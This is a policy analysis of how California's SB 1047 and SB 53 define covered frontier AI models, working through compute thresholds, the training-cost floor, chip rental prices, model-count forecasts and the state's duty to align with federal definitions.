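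His second objection was that the bill applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system, regardless of whether the system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data. On this view, the definition included harmless uses of large models and missed dangerous small ones.

The objection about small models was fair, and the June amendments had made it stronger. The original bill's performance test would have covered some smaller models as algorithms improved. Once Wiener replaced that test with the cost floor, GovOps could not have covered them even by lowering the compute threshold. But the original bill would probably also have missed specialised models that could be dangerous without matching a large model's general performance.

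The objection about use is less convincing for the risks the bill addressed. A developer has to secure a model against theft during training, before anyone uses it, so a rule based on where customers deploy the model would apply too late.

Newsom also wrote that any framework had to "keep pace with the technology itself". He did not mention GovOps's annual updates, the bill's main answer to that concern, or propose a different threshold. He did not object to California having its own definition, and wrote that a "California-only approach may well be warranted", especially if Congress did not act, as long as it rested on evidence.

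The Legislature did not override the veto, so SB 1047 never took effect. GovOps therefore never revised the bill's thresholds, and no developer had to apply its definition alongside the federal one. California had no frontier AI law until it enacted SB 53 a year after the veto.

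## How the two definitions could have come apart

If Governor Newsom had signed SB 1047 and Executive Order 14110 had stayed in force until the end of 2028, developers would have faced two definitions from January 2025, both with a compute threshold of 10^26 operations. Commerce could have changed the federal threshold at any time, while GovOps's first revision of the state definition would have applied from January 2027. Market prices could have made the two definitions cover different models before either agency acted, because SB 1047 also had a training-cost floor.

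### California's effective threshold

A new model had to pass two tests before SB 1047 covered it. Let C be the model's training compute, S the state's compute threshold, F the $100 million floor and p the market price of one operation. The model was covered if C was greater than S and if the cost of the run, p × C, was greater than F. Dividing the cost test by p turns it into a compute test, C > F/p. The model therefore had to exceed the larger of the two numbers:

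T = max(S, F/p)

T is California's effective threshold. The federal definition had no cost floor, so its effective threshold was simply Commerce's number.

Cloud companies charge by the hour, so a developer would have had to work out p from the hourly rental price of a chip, h, and the number of useful operations the chip performs each second, u:

p = h / (3,600 × u)

Nvidia's H100 chip has a rated speed of about 10^15 operations per second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. At 40 percent of that speed, or 4 × 10^14 operations per second, a run of 10^26 operations takes about 69 million chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, the run costs about $139 million, which is above California's $100 million floor, so the floor makes no difference. At $1 per chip-hour, it costs about $69 million, and a model would need about 1.44 × 10^26 operations to reach the floor. A model trained with 1.2 ×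 10^26 operations would then meet the federal definition but not California's, even though officials had not changed either one.

In his August 2024 *Guide to SB 1047*, Zvi Mowshowitz was very confident that 10^26 operations would cost less than $100 million by January 2027. Rental prices have since gone up. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* tracks the posted prices of AI chips (GPUs) at 75 providers. The median hourly price rose from $2.12 in October 2024 to $5.45 in November 2026 for the newest group of chips, and from $1.35 to $1.60 for the H100's generation. Rallies' *H100 GPU Rental Rates Surge 40% to $2.35/Hour* gives a higher price for the H100 alone, up nearly 40 percent since October 2025. The investor Tunguz (2026) reports that the price of Nvidia's newer B200 rose from $2.31 to $4.95 in six weeks that spring.

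The table shows the formula's results for these prices, assuming that a B200 delivers 9 × 10^14 useful operations per second, again 40 percent of its rated speed.

| Chip and date | Price per hour | Cost of 10^26 operations | F/p | Effective threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 generation, November 2026 | $1.60 | $111 million | 0.90 × 10^26 | 10^26 |
| H100, 2026 | $2.35 | $163 million | 0.61 × 10^26 | 10^26 |
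| B200, early March 2026 | $2.31 | $71 million | 1.40 × 10^26 | 1.40 × 10^26 |
| B200, late April 2026 | $4.95 | $153 million | 0.65 × 10^26 | 10^26 |
| Newest chips, November 2026 | $5.45 | $168 million | 0.59 × 10^26 | 10^26 |

These figures are rough because Sarı's groups mix several chips and the table uses the speed of just one chip for each group. They still suggest that the floor would have raised California's threshold in early March 2026 but stopped doing so by late April.

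A developer could also have defended different values of p. SB 1047 counted operations regardless of their precision, and training in 8-bit arithmetic roughly doubles a chip's speed. That would lower the November 2026 costs to between $56 million and $84 million and make Mowshowitz's prediction correct. The bill also referred to average market prices without specifying a contract length, and SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* describes separate price indices for rentals ranging from on-demand to five years. A company that keeps its chips busier also pays less per operation, so its effective threshold would have been higher.

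The floor would probably have mattered again by 2028 even on the 16-bit figures. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that computing power per dollar doubles every 2.1 years, which would raise F/p to between about 1.1 and 1.7 × 10^26 by late 2028. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025), a forecasting study, draws on an estimate that chips become 1.65 times as efficient each year. With constant hourly prices, this faster rate would put F/p between 1.6 and 2.5 × 10^26. The slower rate seems more realistic here, because newer chips usually rent for more.

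Under the formula, GovOps could have done little to widen the definition, because lowering S has no effect when F/p is larger than S. With H100s at $1 an hour, the effective threshold would have stayed at 1.44 × 10^26 even if GovOps had cut S to 10^25. In 2024, Mowshowitz likewise expected that GovOps could raise the threshold but not lower it.

GovOps could have lowered California's threshold a little at November 2026 prices, to somewhere between 0.6 and 0.9 × 10^26 operations. An H100 would have had to rent for more than $14 an hour for the threshold to fall to the European Union's 10^25.

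### How many models pass a fixed threshold

Officials would have had good reason to revise both numbers, because more models pass a fixed threshold every year. Arnold and Bernardo warned in 2025 that numerical thresholds are "particularly at risk of becoming obsolete". Kumar and Manning estimated how quickly this would happen.

They start by estimating the total compute the world will use for AI. One forecast has it growing 3.4-fold a year, while past training data suggest 6.3-fold. They give the lower figure three times as much weight, which produces a median of about 4.1-fold. They then assume that 40 percent of this compute goes into training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30 percent in 2027 and 2028. They divide that training compute among models of different sizes according to the pattern from 2017 to 2023. In 2023, for instance, models within a factor of ten of the largest one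 accounted for about 90 percent of training compute. They run the calculation 1,000 times, varying the growth rate, the share of compute that goes to the largest model, and the split between large and small models.

The table gives their median forecast for the total number of models released by the end of each year, with the 90 percent range in brackets.

| End of year | Above 10^25 | Above 10^26 | Above 10^27 |
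|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 0 (0–0) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 2 (0–5) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 10 (1–20) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 27 (9–56) |

When Kumar and Manning applied the method to 2020 through 2023, every actual count fell within their ranges. They had fitted the method to data that included those years, so this supports it less than a test on new data would. Their medians are likely to be low because the underlying database, from the research group Epoch AI, lists only notable models, but the counts cover models from every country, including some that American law would not reach.

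Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) instead projects the size of the largest training run, which grows about 4.6-fold a year in the central scenario, and then estimates how many models will come close to it. It forecasts about 30 models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 (10 in the low scenario and 80 in the high one) and more than 200 by the start of 2030. The central figure for 2027 is close to Kumar and Manning's 24 for the end of 2026, but both forecasts rely on the same database, so they could share its errors.

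Actual counts were in line with the forecasts up to mid-2025. Epoch AI then listed 33 models at or above 10^25 and another 22 that might have been. Only two, xAI's Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, had estimates above 10^26. In April 2026 Bertuzzi reported that tens of models were expected to pass the EU's 10^25 threshold within months. Chip supply has also kept up. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights* from October 2026, the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Kumar and Manning's lower growth estimate assumed that the world's stock would grow 2.25-fold. Their forecast could still be too high if developers use more of that compute to run models and less to train them.

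Kumar and Manning also forecast how many new models a threshold tied to the largest training run would cover. For example, a regulator might announce every three months that the rules cover any new model with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest existing one. The median forecast stays at 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, with 90 percent ranges from 6 to 35. GovOps could have used this method to choose its number each year. If Commerce had kept a fixed 10^26, the two thresholds would have moved further apart with each revision.

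### Revisions and revocation

GovOps might well have raised its threshold in the first revision. One reason the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection gave for the revision power was to avoid "overwhelming" the state office overseeing developers. With some 24 models above 10^26 by the end of 2026, the office's workload would have been a practical concern. If GovOps had moved the threshold to 3 × 10^26, a developer with a model of 2 × 10^26 would have kept reporting to Commerce but would no longer have had safety duties in California.

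Commerce might have changed its threshold before California did. Steptoe's *BIS Proposes New Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models and Computing Clusters*, a law firm's summary of the September 2024 proposal, reports that the Bureau of Industry and Security expected to update its technical parameters over time. If Commerce had raised the threshold to 10^27, only California would have covered models between 10^26 and 10^27. GovOps could have matched the new number, but normally only at its next annual revision, so the definitions could have differed for a year even if both governments wanted them to agree.

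Lowering the federal threshold would have caused a longer-lasting difference. Commerce might have lowered it to 10^25 because better algorithms had made smaller models dangerous. GovOps could have adopted the same number for the same reason, but the cost floor would have kept most of those models out of California's definition until the Legislature changed the floor. By Kumar and Manning's median projections, the federal definition would have covered 165 models by the end of 2028, and California's no more than about 81.

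The table applies these changes to four real models, using Epoch AI's compute estimates and an H100 price of $2 an hour. Each of the last three columns changes one number and leaves the other at 10^26.

| Model | Training compute | Market cost | Both at 10^26 | GovOps at 3 × 10^26 | Commerce at 10^27 | Commerce at 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-3 | 4.6 × 10^26 | $639 million | Both | Both | California only | Both |
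| Claude Opus 4 | 1.5 × 10^26 | $208 million | Both | Federal only | California only | Both |
| GPT-4.5 | 6.4 × 10^25 | $89 million | Neither | Neither | Neither | Federal only |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | $53 million | Neither | Neither | Neither | Federal only |

If GovOps had followed Commerce in lowering the threshold to 10^25, the last column would look the same, because GPT-4.5 and Llama 3.1 405B would both have cost less than $100 million. The row for Claude Opus 4 is the least certain, because Epoch AI labels its estimate speculative and thinks the true figure is probably between 0.5 and 2 × 10^26, so the model may never have passed the threshold. When Epoch AI infers a model's compute from its test scores, its estimates are off by a factor of 2.2 on average, so outsiders would often have been unable to tell which definition a model met.

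Revisions would also have affected existing models differently. The federal draft covered training runs that were under way or planned within six months, so a new threshold would mainly have changed future reports. SB 1047's duties lasted as long as a model was in use, and the bill had no transitional rule for models that had already been trained. If GovOps had raised the threshold, a two-year-old model could have been released from its annual audit, and if it had lowered the threshold, a developer could have faced audits it had never planned for. Under a literal reading, even the inflation adjustment could have removed a model from coverage. A model that cost $101 million in 2025 would no longer have been covered in 2026 once the floor reached $103 million.

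President Trump revoked the executive order on 20 January 2025, less than three weeks after SB 1047 would have taken effect. California would then have had the only general definition for safety purposes. Developers would have had only one definition to apply, but it would have been the one with the heavier duties. The export rule's 10^26 threshold was still in the federal regulations, but GovOps could reasonably have given it little weight because it served a different purpose.

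### One number, different ways of counting

The two definitions would have differed from the start, even with both thresholds at 10^26 operations. The Bureau's September 2024 draft applied to single training runs, while SB 1047 applied to models and did not define "trained".

A developer might have used 0.8 × 10^26 operations for pre-training and 0.4 × 10^26 for reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's better answers to practice problems, for a total of 1.2 × 10^26. Under the federal draft, the developer could have argued that these were two runs and that neither was large enough to report. In California, the model would have passed the compute test if a court read "trained" to include every stage, but not if it read the word to mean initial training only.

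SB 1047 also did not settle whether generating practice answers for reinforcement learning counts as training, though this uses much of the method's compute. *The Limits of Thresholds*, by the AI company Cohere, suggests that policymakers define more clearly how developers should measure operations. Without a clearer definition, two governments could keep the same compute threshold and still disagree about the status of more models each year as post-training takes a larger share of compute.

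The difference would have been clearest for companies that build on other developers' models. Suppose a company takes an open model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations and fine-tunes it with another 5 × 10^25. At $1.60 an hour for an H100, the fine-tuning costs about $56 million. The run exceeds both of SB 1047's limits for fine-tuning, 3 × 10^25 operations and $10 million, so the company would have become the developer of a new covered model. The same run was half the size at which the federal draft required reporting.

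The two definitions also covered different kinds of models and companies. A model trained on DNA sequences with 2 × 10^24 operations exceeded the federal order's 10^23 threshold for biological models, but California had no such threshold. The federal draft applied to American companies and to any person or company in the United States, as Paul, Weiss' *Commerce Proposes Rule to Collect Frontier AI and Computing Cluster Data* explains. SB 1047's definition of a developer had no geographic limit, so a French company that offered a large model in California might have had duties there but none under the federal draft.

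JD Supra's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* notes that SB 1047's definition of a computing cluster copied the order's speed and network figures but not its requirement that the machines be in one data centre. The Bureau's draft would have removed that difference.

### The fragmentation argument in 2024

Critics in 2024 argued that regulation would fragment, with companies facing a different AI law in each state and another from the federal government. It is hard to find anyone who objected specifically that the two definitions might diverge.

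Trade associations made this argument most often. In May, a coalition letter published by SIIA (2024), which represents software companies, claimed that SB 1047 would add confusion to an "already-fragmenting" regulatory landscape and create "inconsistencies with federal regulations". The California Chamber of Commerce used the same "inconsistencies" phrase in its June objections. An August letter from CCIA (2024), another technology trade association, called for a national approach and argued that the federal government was already acting. In September, CCIA's 2024 veto request to Newsom stressed national consistency and the need to follow federal guidance on some issues.

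In a letter to the Speaker of the California Assembly, House Science Committee Democrats cited "significant disagreement" among AI safety researchers about scope, taxonomies and definitions. They argued that the science was too immature to support a strict law, but that immaturity would be a problem for a federal definition as well.

Lawyers noticed that both thresholds could change, but Covington, the law firm that runs the blog Inside Global Tech, did not present this as a risk when it compared the two agencies' powers. Some supporters of SB 1047 treated its link to federal policy as an advantage. A coalition that included the policy group The Future Society described the bill as building on executive orders from Biden and Newsom.

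The issue may have drawn little interest because the thresholds were identical in 2024, GovOps could not change its threshold until 2027, and critics had more urgent complaints about liability and open models. Maldonado made the specific argument two years later, once several states had their own laws. She proposes a single federal definition that is based on capabilities and regularly updated.

One reply to the fragmentation argument is that the largest developers were too far above the threshold for small changes to affect them. Training Grok-3 took 4.6 times as much compute as either government's threshold. If the largest training runs grow 4.6-fold a year, a successor one year later would use about 2 × 10^27 operations and would still be covered if both governments raised their thresholds to 10^27. A company in that position could comply with both laws and largely ignore changes to the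 thresholds.

This is a good reply for a company's largest model, but the duties applied to each model separately, and leading developers also train smaller ones. Epoch AI's speculative estimate of the training compute for Claude Sonnet 4, Anthropic's mid-sized model in 2025, is 5 × 10^25 operations. A successor with four times the compute would use 2 × 10^26. Both definitions would cover it at first, but it would drop out of California's if GovOps raised the threshold to 3 × 10^26, or out of the federal one if Commerce raised its threshold to 10^27. Still, Anthropic would already have had a safety protocol and an auditor for its larger models, so the extra cost of covering another would have been modest.

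A stronger reply is that the duties differed anyway. Commerce wanted reports, while SB 1047 would have required developers to have a safety protocol and a way to shut the model down before training began, hire an outside auditor every year from 2026, and report safety incidents within 72 hours. The penalties also differed greatly. Mayer Brown (2024) lists a fine of up to $10,000 or up to a year in prison for breaking the federal reporting rules. Under SB 1047, the maximum fine for a first violation that caused harm would have been $13.9 million for a training run priced at $139 million.

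Identical definitions would have left all of these duties in place. They would have saved developers only the work of deciding which laws covered each model, which for most models meant comparing a compute estimate with two thresholds. Matching thresholds would therefore have done little to answer the trade associations' complaint about inconsistent rules, which had more to do with what the laws required than with which models they covered.

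### Who would have paid near the threshold

Differences between the definitions would have mattered most to a company whose largest model was trained with close to 10^26 operations. A small change in price, threshold or counting method could have decided whether it had to write a safety protocol, while a company with a larger model would have needed one anyway.

Suppose such a company planned a run of 1.2 × 10^26 operations on rented B200s in spring 2026. At early March prices, the run would have cost about $86 million, so only the federal definition would have covered the model. If the company had started in late April, the run would have cost about $183 million, and SB 1047 would have covered the model too. SB 1047 required the safety protocol, security measures and shutdown capability before training began, so the company would have had six weeks to prepare them. An average that included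 long-term contracts would have risen less than these prices, but the company could not have been sure that the Attorney General would accept it.

A cautious company would have prepared for both laws from the beginning. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* identifies this as a problem with unclear definitions, which lead some companies to do more than the law requires and others to break it by accident. In this example, though, the uncertainty comes from California's own cost floor, so a matching federal compute threshold would not have removed it.

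The number of affected models would have grown. Kumar and Manning's medians imply roughly 50 models between 10^26 and 10^27 by the end of 2028. If their compute is spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, about 16 of them would lie between 1 and 2 × 10^26, where prices alone could plausibly have made the two definitions differ. Some of those would be mid-sized models from the leading companies, so the number of smaller developers affected would have been lower.

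Fine-tuners would have had a harder time determining their status under the law. A company that spent heavily on improving someone else's open model would have needed to know whether the original was a covered model. That depended on how much compute the original developer had used and on market prices when that training began, perhaps two years earlier. If the developer had not published its compute, the fine-tuner would have had to rely on an outside estimate, with the errors that Epoch AI reports.

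Cloud providers would also have needed to follow both definitions. SB 1047 would have required the operator of a large cluster to collect identifying information whenever a customer used enough computing resources to train a covered model, and to assess whether the customer intended to train one. The planned federal rule on foreign customers had its own test, which Commerce could change separately. Providers could have had to change how they screened customers each time either government revised its test or, in California, when their own rental prices fell.

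## California's SB 53 and its duty to align with federal definitions

SB 53, Senator Wiener's second frontier AI bill, keeps SB 1047's compute threshold of 10^26 operations. It also requires the California Department of Technology to review the law's definitions every year and recommend changes to match federal definitions. The Legislature decides whether to make the changes. Governor Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

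### Who the law covers

The California Department of Technology's website defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. SB 1047 and the federal draft of September 2024 had left open whether to count this later work. Under SB 53, a developer that uses 0.8 × 10^26 operations for pre-training and 0.4 × 10^26 for reinforcement learning has trained a frontier model. The total probably also includes the operations used to generate practice answers, since the definition refers to "computing for" reinforcement learning, but a company could dispute that.

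A model can also cross the threshold after its release. Suppose a developer trains a model with 0.7 × 10^26 operations and uses another 0.1 × 10^26 for each later update. The fourth update brings the total to 1.1 × 10^26, and the model becomes a frontier model without any change in the law or the market.

SB 53 is simpler than SB 1047 for companies that fine-tune other developers' models. A company is a frontier developer only if it uses, or intends to use, enough compute itself to meet the threshold. A company that adds 5 × 10^25 operations to an open model trained with 2 × 10^26 is not a frontier developer, and it does not need to find out how much compute the original developer used. SB 1047 would have made the same company responsible for a new covered model.

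SB 53 has no training-cost floor, so chip rental prices no longer affect which models the law covers. It has a revenue test for developers instead, under which a frontier developer is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year.

*SB 53* (2025), a September analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes the different duties of frontier developers and large frontier developers. Every frontier developer must publish a short report when it releases a frontier model, covering details such as the model's intended uses and supported languages. It must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. A large frontier developer must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and summarise its risk assessments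 when it releases a model. It must send the Office a summary of any assessment of the risks from using its models internally, normally every three months. Large frontier developers can be fined up to $1 million per violation.

Most of the duties therefore depend on both the compute and revenue tests, as the Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted in October 2025. Outside analysts then thought only a few models exceeded the compute threshold. A company with a frontier model and $300 million in revenue has the lighter duties. If its revenue rises to $600 million in 2027, it takes on the heavier duties in 2028, even if its model hasn't changed.

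The revenue test is easier to predict than SB 1047's cost floor, because a company knows last year's revenue but has to estimate a market price. But revenue is a poor measure of a young AI company's resources. A start-up could raise several billion dollars from investors, spend it on training a model with well over 10^26 operations, and have almost no sales. California would require little more from the start-up than a basic report and notice of any serious incident.

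The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations, CCIA and TechNet, objected to the revenue test in a joint letter that the committee quotes. They wanted the law to focus on a model's risk, whatever the developer's size. They cited *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which warns that tests based on a developer's size can miss small companies with powerful models, such as China's DeepSeek, and cover large companies from other industries that are just trying out AI. The general point is sound, but DeepSeek is a poor example for SB 53. Its best-known models in early 2025 took only a few percent of 10^26 operations to train, so the law would not have covered them even without a revenue test. The compute threshold also excludes a bank or retailer that is experimenting with small models.

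Anthropic, which supported the bill, argued instead that smaller companies are less likely to develop powerful models and should not face unnecessary burdens.

### The Attorney General's lost power

According to the same committee's July 2025 analysis, also titled *SB 53* (2025), the bill then applied to "large developers", meaning anyone who had trained a foundation model with more than 10^26 operations. It still would have let the Attorney General replace that definition by regulation from 1 January 2027 and update it every year. If the Attorney General did nothing, the original definition would have stayed in force.

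The Attorney General could use this power only to cover well-resourced developers at the frontier. If smaller developers, or those well behind the frontier, turned out to pose a substantial catastrophic risk, the Attorney General had to promptly send the Legislature a proposal and wait for a new statute. An earlier California Legislature analysis quotes a statement in support of the bill that described the power as a way to "keep up with technological developments" while still covering only well-resourced developers at the frontier.

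The July text also applied to more models. Once a company had trained one model above the threshold, its duties extended to its other foundation models unless its safety protocol explained why they posed no material catastrophic risk. A leading developer's mid-sized model, trained with 5 × 10^25 operations, could have come under the law because the developer had also trained a model above the threshold. Small changes to the threshold would have mattered less to such a company.

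Amendments in early September left out models below the compute threshold and deleted the Attorney General's power, leaving CDT to advise the Legislature. They also raised the revenue test from $100 million, the figure the committee had added in July, to $500 million. The committee described these and other changes as a response to opponents' concerns. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) likewise reports that lawmakers weakened the bill after the technology industry lobbied them.

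According to the July analysis, the Attorney General only had to take federal and international thresholds into account, much as GovOps would have under SB 1047. The analysis lists no duty to align with federal definitions. That duty appears in the enacted law, so legislators seem to have added it at about the time they removed the power to change definitions by regulation.

| | SB 1047, final text | SB 53, July 2025 | SB 53, enacted |
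|---|---|---|---|
| Money test | Training cost above $100 million | Developer's revenue above $100 million, added by the committee | Developer's revenue above $500 million, for the heavier duties |
| Who can change the definition | GovOps, by regulation | Attorney General, by regulation | Legislature, with CDT's advice |
| Role of federal definitions | GovOps considers them | Attorney General considers them | CDT considers them, and must align with a law or regulation where this fits the act's purposes |

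### An agency that can only recommend

The main drawback of this arrangement is delay. GovOps would have had to put new thresholds in place by 1 January 2027. CDT must deliver its first report by the same date, but a bill based on it would have to pass both houses in 2027 and would normally take effect on 1 January 2028, unless a two-thirds vote made it effective immediately. The Legislature can also ignore the report, and 10^26 would then remain the threshold, however outdated it became.

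*California's AI law works by staying narrow*, a commentary from the free-market Reason Foundation, says it is unclear whether CDT can persuade the Legislature to keep the threshold up to date. It estimates that algorithms often double in efficiency every 16 months. At that rate, a capability that took 10^26 operations when Newsom signed SB 53 would take about 3.1 × 10^25 by January 2028, the earliest a new definition would normally take effect.

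CDT can, however, suggest changes that no agency could have made under SB 1047, which would have let GovOps change only the compute thresholds. CDT may recommend changes to all three definitions, including the $500 million figure, and according to the committee's September analysis, it can also propose criteria based on what models can do. This is close to the advice in *The California Report* that policymakers should be able to change the metrics as well as the numbers.

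Legislators can also adjust the duties when they change the definition. An agency that lowers a threshold brings smaller companies under the existing rules, while a statute can give those companies lighter ones. A statutory change is also less likely to surprise developers, because a bill is normally public for months before it becomes law.

The enacted section on definitions drops both the Attorney General's power and the requirement to alert the Legislature if smaller or less advanced developers become dangerous. The California Department of Technology (CDT) could still raise the issue, but its instructions concern models "at the frontier" and "well-resourced" developers.

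### The criteria for CDT's review

Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* requires CDT to assess recent evidence each year and recommend "whether and how" to update the three definitions, so CDT may advise no change. The definitions should reflect technological developments, scientific literature and widely accepted national and international standards, wording SB 1047 also used.

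The section also specifies that "frontier model" should apply to models at the frontier of AI development, "frontier developer" to companies at the frontier, and "large frontier developer" to well-resourced ones. Read literally, the standard for "frontier model" is a reason to raise the compute threshold over time. If the largest training runs reach 5 × 10^27 operations, a model trained with 10^26, a fiftieth as many, is hardly at the frontier.

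The committee had a different reason for regular reviews. It expected that better training methods might reduce the compute needed to build a model capable of catastrophic harm, which would be a reason to lower the threshold. CDT could cite the statute's wording to support raising the threshold, or the act's concern with catastrophic risk to support keeping it or adding a test of capabilities.

CDT must also take three practical questions into account:

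- **Early determination.** Can a developer tell whether the law will cover it before it starts to train or deploy a model?
- **Simplicity.** How hard is it to work out whether the law covers a model or a company?
- **Outside verifiability.** Can someone other than the developer check the answer?

A developer can usually tell before training whether a model will cross a compute threshold, although later updates can push it over. Developers can't run a capability test until the model exists. A company can easily determine its revenue, but only for the previous year, so one planning a long project may not know which duties will apply when it finishes.

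A single number also does better on the second question, though counting several stages of training makes it harder to calculate. On the third, both of SB 53's tests are weaker than they look, because outsiders' compute estimates can be off by a factor of two and private companies generally do not have to publish their revenue. CDT could help by recommending that developers disclose their compute to the state, but that would be a new duty rather than a new definition, so it falls outside the task the section gives CDT.

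Together these criteria make it hard for CDT to recommend replacing compute with capabilities, even though the committee expressly allowed for it. But CDT only has to take the criteria into account, and a combined test might satisfy them. For example, the law could cover every model above 10^26 operations, plus any smaller model that performs as well on named benchmarks after training. The first part would let most developers know early whether the law covers their model, and the second would cover efficient models, as SB 1047's original performance test was meant to do.

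### How the alignment clause works

The first criterion in the list requires the California Department of Technology to take into account similar thresholds in international standards or in federal "law, guidance, or regulations" for managing catastrophic risk. The department must also bring its recommendations into line with a definition "adopted in a federal law or regulation", as far as the act's purposes allow.

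The word "guidance" appears only in the first part. If a federal institute published a voluntary guide that defined frontier models as those above 10^27 operations, CDT would have to consider the figure but could reject it for any sensible reason. If Congress put 10^27 in a statute, or an agency put it in a binding regulation, CDT would have to recommend the same figure unless it could show a conflict with the act's purposes. International standards also fall under the first part, so CDT has no duty to follow the European Union's threshold of 10^25.

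The distinction makes sense because an agency can issue or withdraw guidance quickly, without the public comment that a regulation normally requires. But the clause does not mention executive orders, so the effect of the 2026 federal order depends partly on how CDT classifies it.

The duty covers only federal definitions that have been "adopted", so a bill in Congress or a proposed regulation does not trigger it. For example, Commerce proposed a reporting rule in September 2024 but never made it final, so the rule would not have triggered the duty even if SB 53 had been in force then.

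It is also unclear whether the clause covers federal definitions written for other purposes. Its first part is limited to thresholds for managing catastrophic risk, but its second refers only to "a definition". The January 2025 export rule, which was still in the regulations in mid-2026, also uses 10^26 but has its own counting method and a threshold that can rise. Read literally, the clause might require CDT to consider recommending those features. It is more natural to read the second part as also limited to catastrophic risk, because both parts belong to one sentence on that subject and an export control has little to do with safety disclosures.

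### The exception for the act's purposes

Section 22757.14 does not list the purposes that can justify a departure from a federal definition. The California Department of Technology (CDT) would have to infer them from the rest of the act, which focuses on public information about catastrophic risks. The act defines a catastrophic risk as one where a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, for example because a model helps someone make a biological weapon.

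If Congress raised the federal threshold to 10^27 operations because very few models below it had shown dangerous abilities, the California Department of Technology (CDT) would find it hard to refuse to align, since SB 53 addresses the same risk. CDT would have a good case for keeping 10^26 if Congress chose 10^27 mainly to spare companies paperwork and models trained with 3 × 10^26 operations could already help with weapons.

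The exception also allows partial alignment, because the duty applies "to the extent that" the federal definition is consistent with the act. CDT could recommend adopting a federal method of counting operations but keeping California's threshold. That might be the most useful kind of alignment for developers, who could then calculate one total for each model and compare it with both thresholds.

CDT first judges what the purposes allow, and the Legislature can disagree. A developer would probably struggle to challenge CDT's judgment in court, because a recommendation does not change anyone's legal duties.

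The clause's main limit is that the duty to align applies only to the content of CDT's report. If Congress adopted a 10^27 threshold in March 2027, CDT's first report would already have been due. The next is due by 1 January 2028, and a statute based on it would normally take effect in January 2029. For almost two years, California would cover models between 10^26 and 10^27 that the federal definition did not, unless legislators acted sooner on their own or federal law displaced SB 53. Under SB 1047, GovOps could have made the same change by regulation at its next annual update, though it would have had no duty to do so.

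### Accepting federal incident reports

SB 53 has a second link to federal rules that does not depend on new legislation. The Office of Emergency Services may adopt regulations that designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document as an acceptable way to meet the state's incident-reporting requirements. According to the committee's September analysis, the federal standard must be at least as strict as California's and meant to deal with catastrophic risk. The committee thought this might lay the groundwork for a national reporting standard.

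Federal guidance can have the same effect as a law or regulation under SB 53's provision for accepting equivalent reports, but not under its alignment clause. The difference is reasonable because accepting equivalent reports spares companies duplicate work without changing which companies have to report.

The provision is narrow, however. The Office may designate a federal standard but does not have to, and designation would not remove a large frontier developer's other duties in California, such as publishing its framework and release reports. Designation also would not make the definitions match. If the federal standard applied only above 10^27 operations, a company that trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations would still be a frontier developer in California and would have to report its incidents there.

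### The first review

CDT collected views on the three definitions through an online form with a field for each. Anyone could respond, as an individual or for an organisation, but CDT said it would review only responses that arrived before 1 June 2026. It also held information sessions and told respondents that it might publish every response with the sender's name.

Public arguments over the bill indicate the choices CDT faces. The Chamber of Commerce and its allies wanted a risk-based test for models, which would mean dropping or changing the revenue test. Anthropic favoured limiting the law to large companies. Reason Foundation wanted California to keep updating its definition of the frontier, and wanted states to follow the same national and international standards so that developers would not face a different definition in each state.

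California's register of agency reports showed no filing from the California Department of Technology in early August 2026 (*Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*). The first report is due on 1 January 2027.

### New proposals in November 2026

Shortly before CDT's report was due, *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on how to carry out SB 53, listed "which companies should be subject to these policies" among the choices that will shape California's approach for years. It describes SB 53 as a way to produce evidence about AI risks while policymakers are still unsure what rules to write. On that view, the definition also determines which companies provide the evidence. If start-ups with little revenue face only the lighter duties, the state will learn much less about how they assess their models.

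Ziosi and colleagues also argue that the governance of advanced AI should go beyond SB 53. Among other things, they want California to respond to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems take over developing more capable AI.

GovOps released a second report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, on 18 November. It followed an executive order that Newsom issued in September after a series of incidents with AI systems. Kuang (2026) reports in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* that the order revived parts of SB 1047, including the idea of a "kill switch" for dangerous models.

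The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) summarises the GovOps recommendations. Under these recommendations, the state would set baseline standards that "all AI companies must follow" and require independent testing during training, development and deployment. The state could also order an emergency shutdown and limit recursive self-improvement.

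"All AI companies" is far broader than SB 53's definitions. If legislators took it literally, the baseline standards would need no compute threshold and would apply even to a company that fine-tunes small models for dentists. The same summary refers to independent oversight of "powerful AI models", which suggests that some of the duties would apply to fewer companies. Legislators would still have to define "powerful", and the heavier the duties, the more that definition would matter to a developer near the threshold. Publishing a framework that wasn't strictly required takes little effort, but independent testing throughout training is a much larger commitment.

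These proposals may reach the Legislature at the same time as CDT's advice. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has said he will work with legislators from January to carry out the GovOps recommendations. CDT is a department within GovOps, so one agency is responsible for both sets of recommendations, and legislators could revise the definitions and the duties in one bill.

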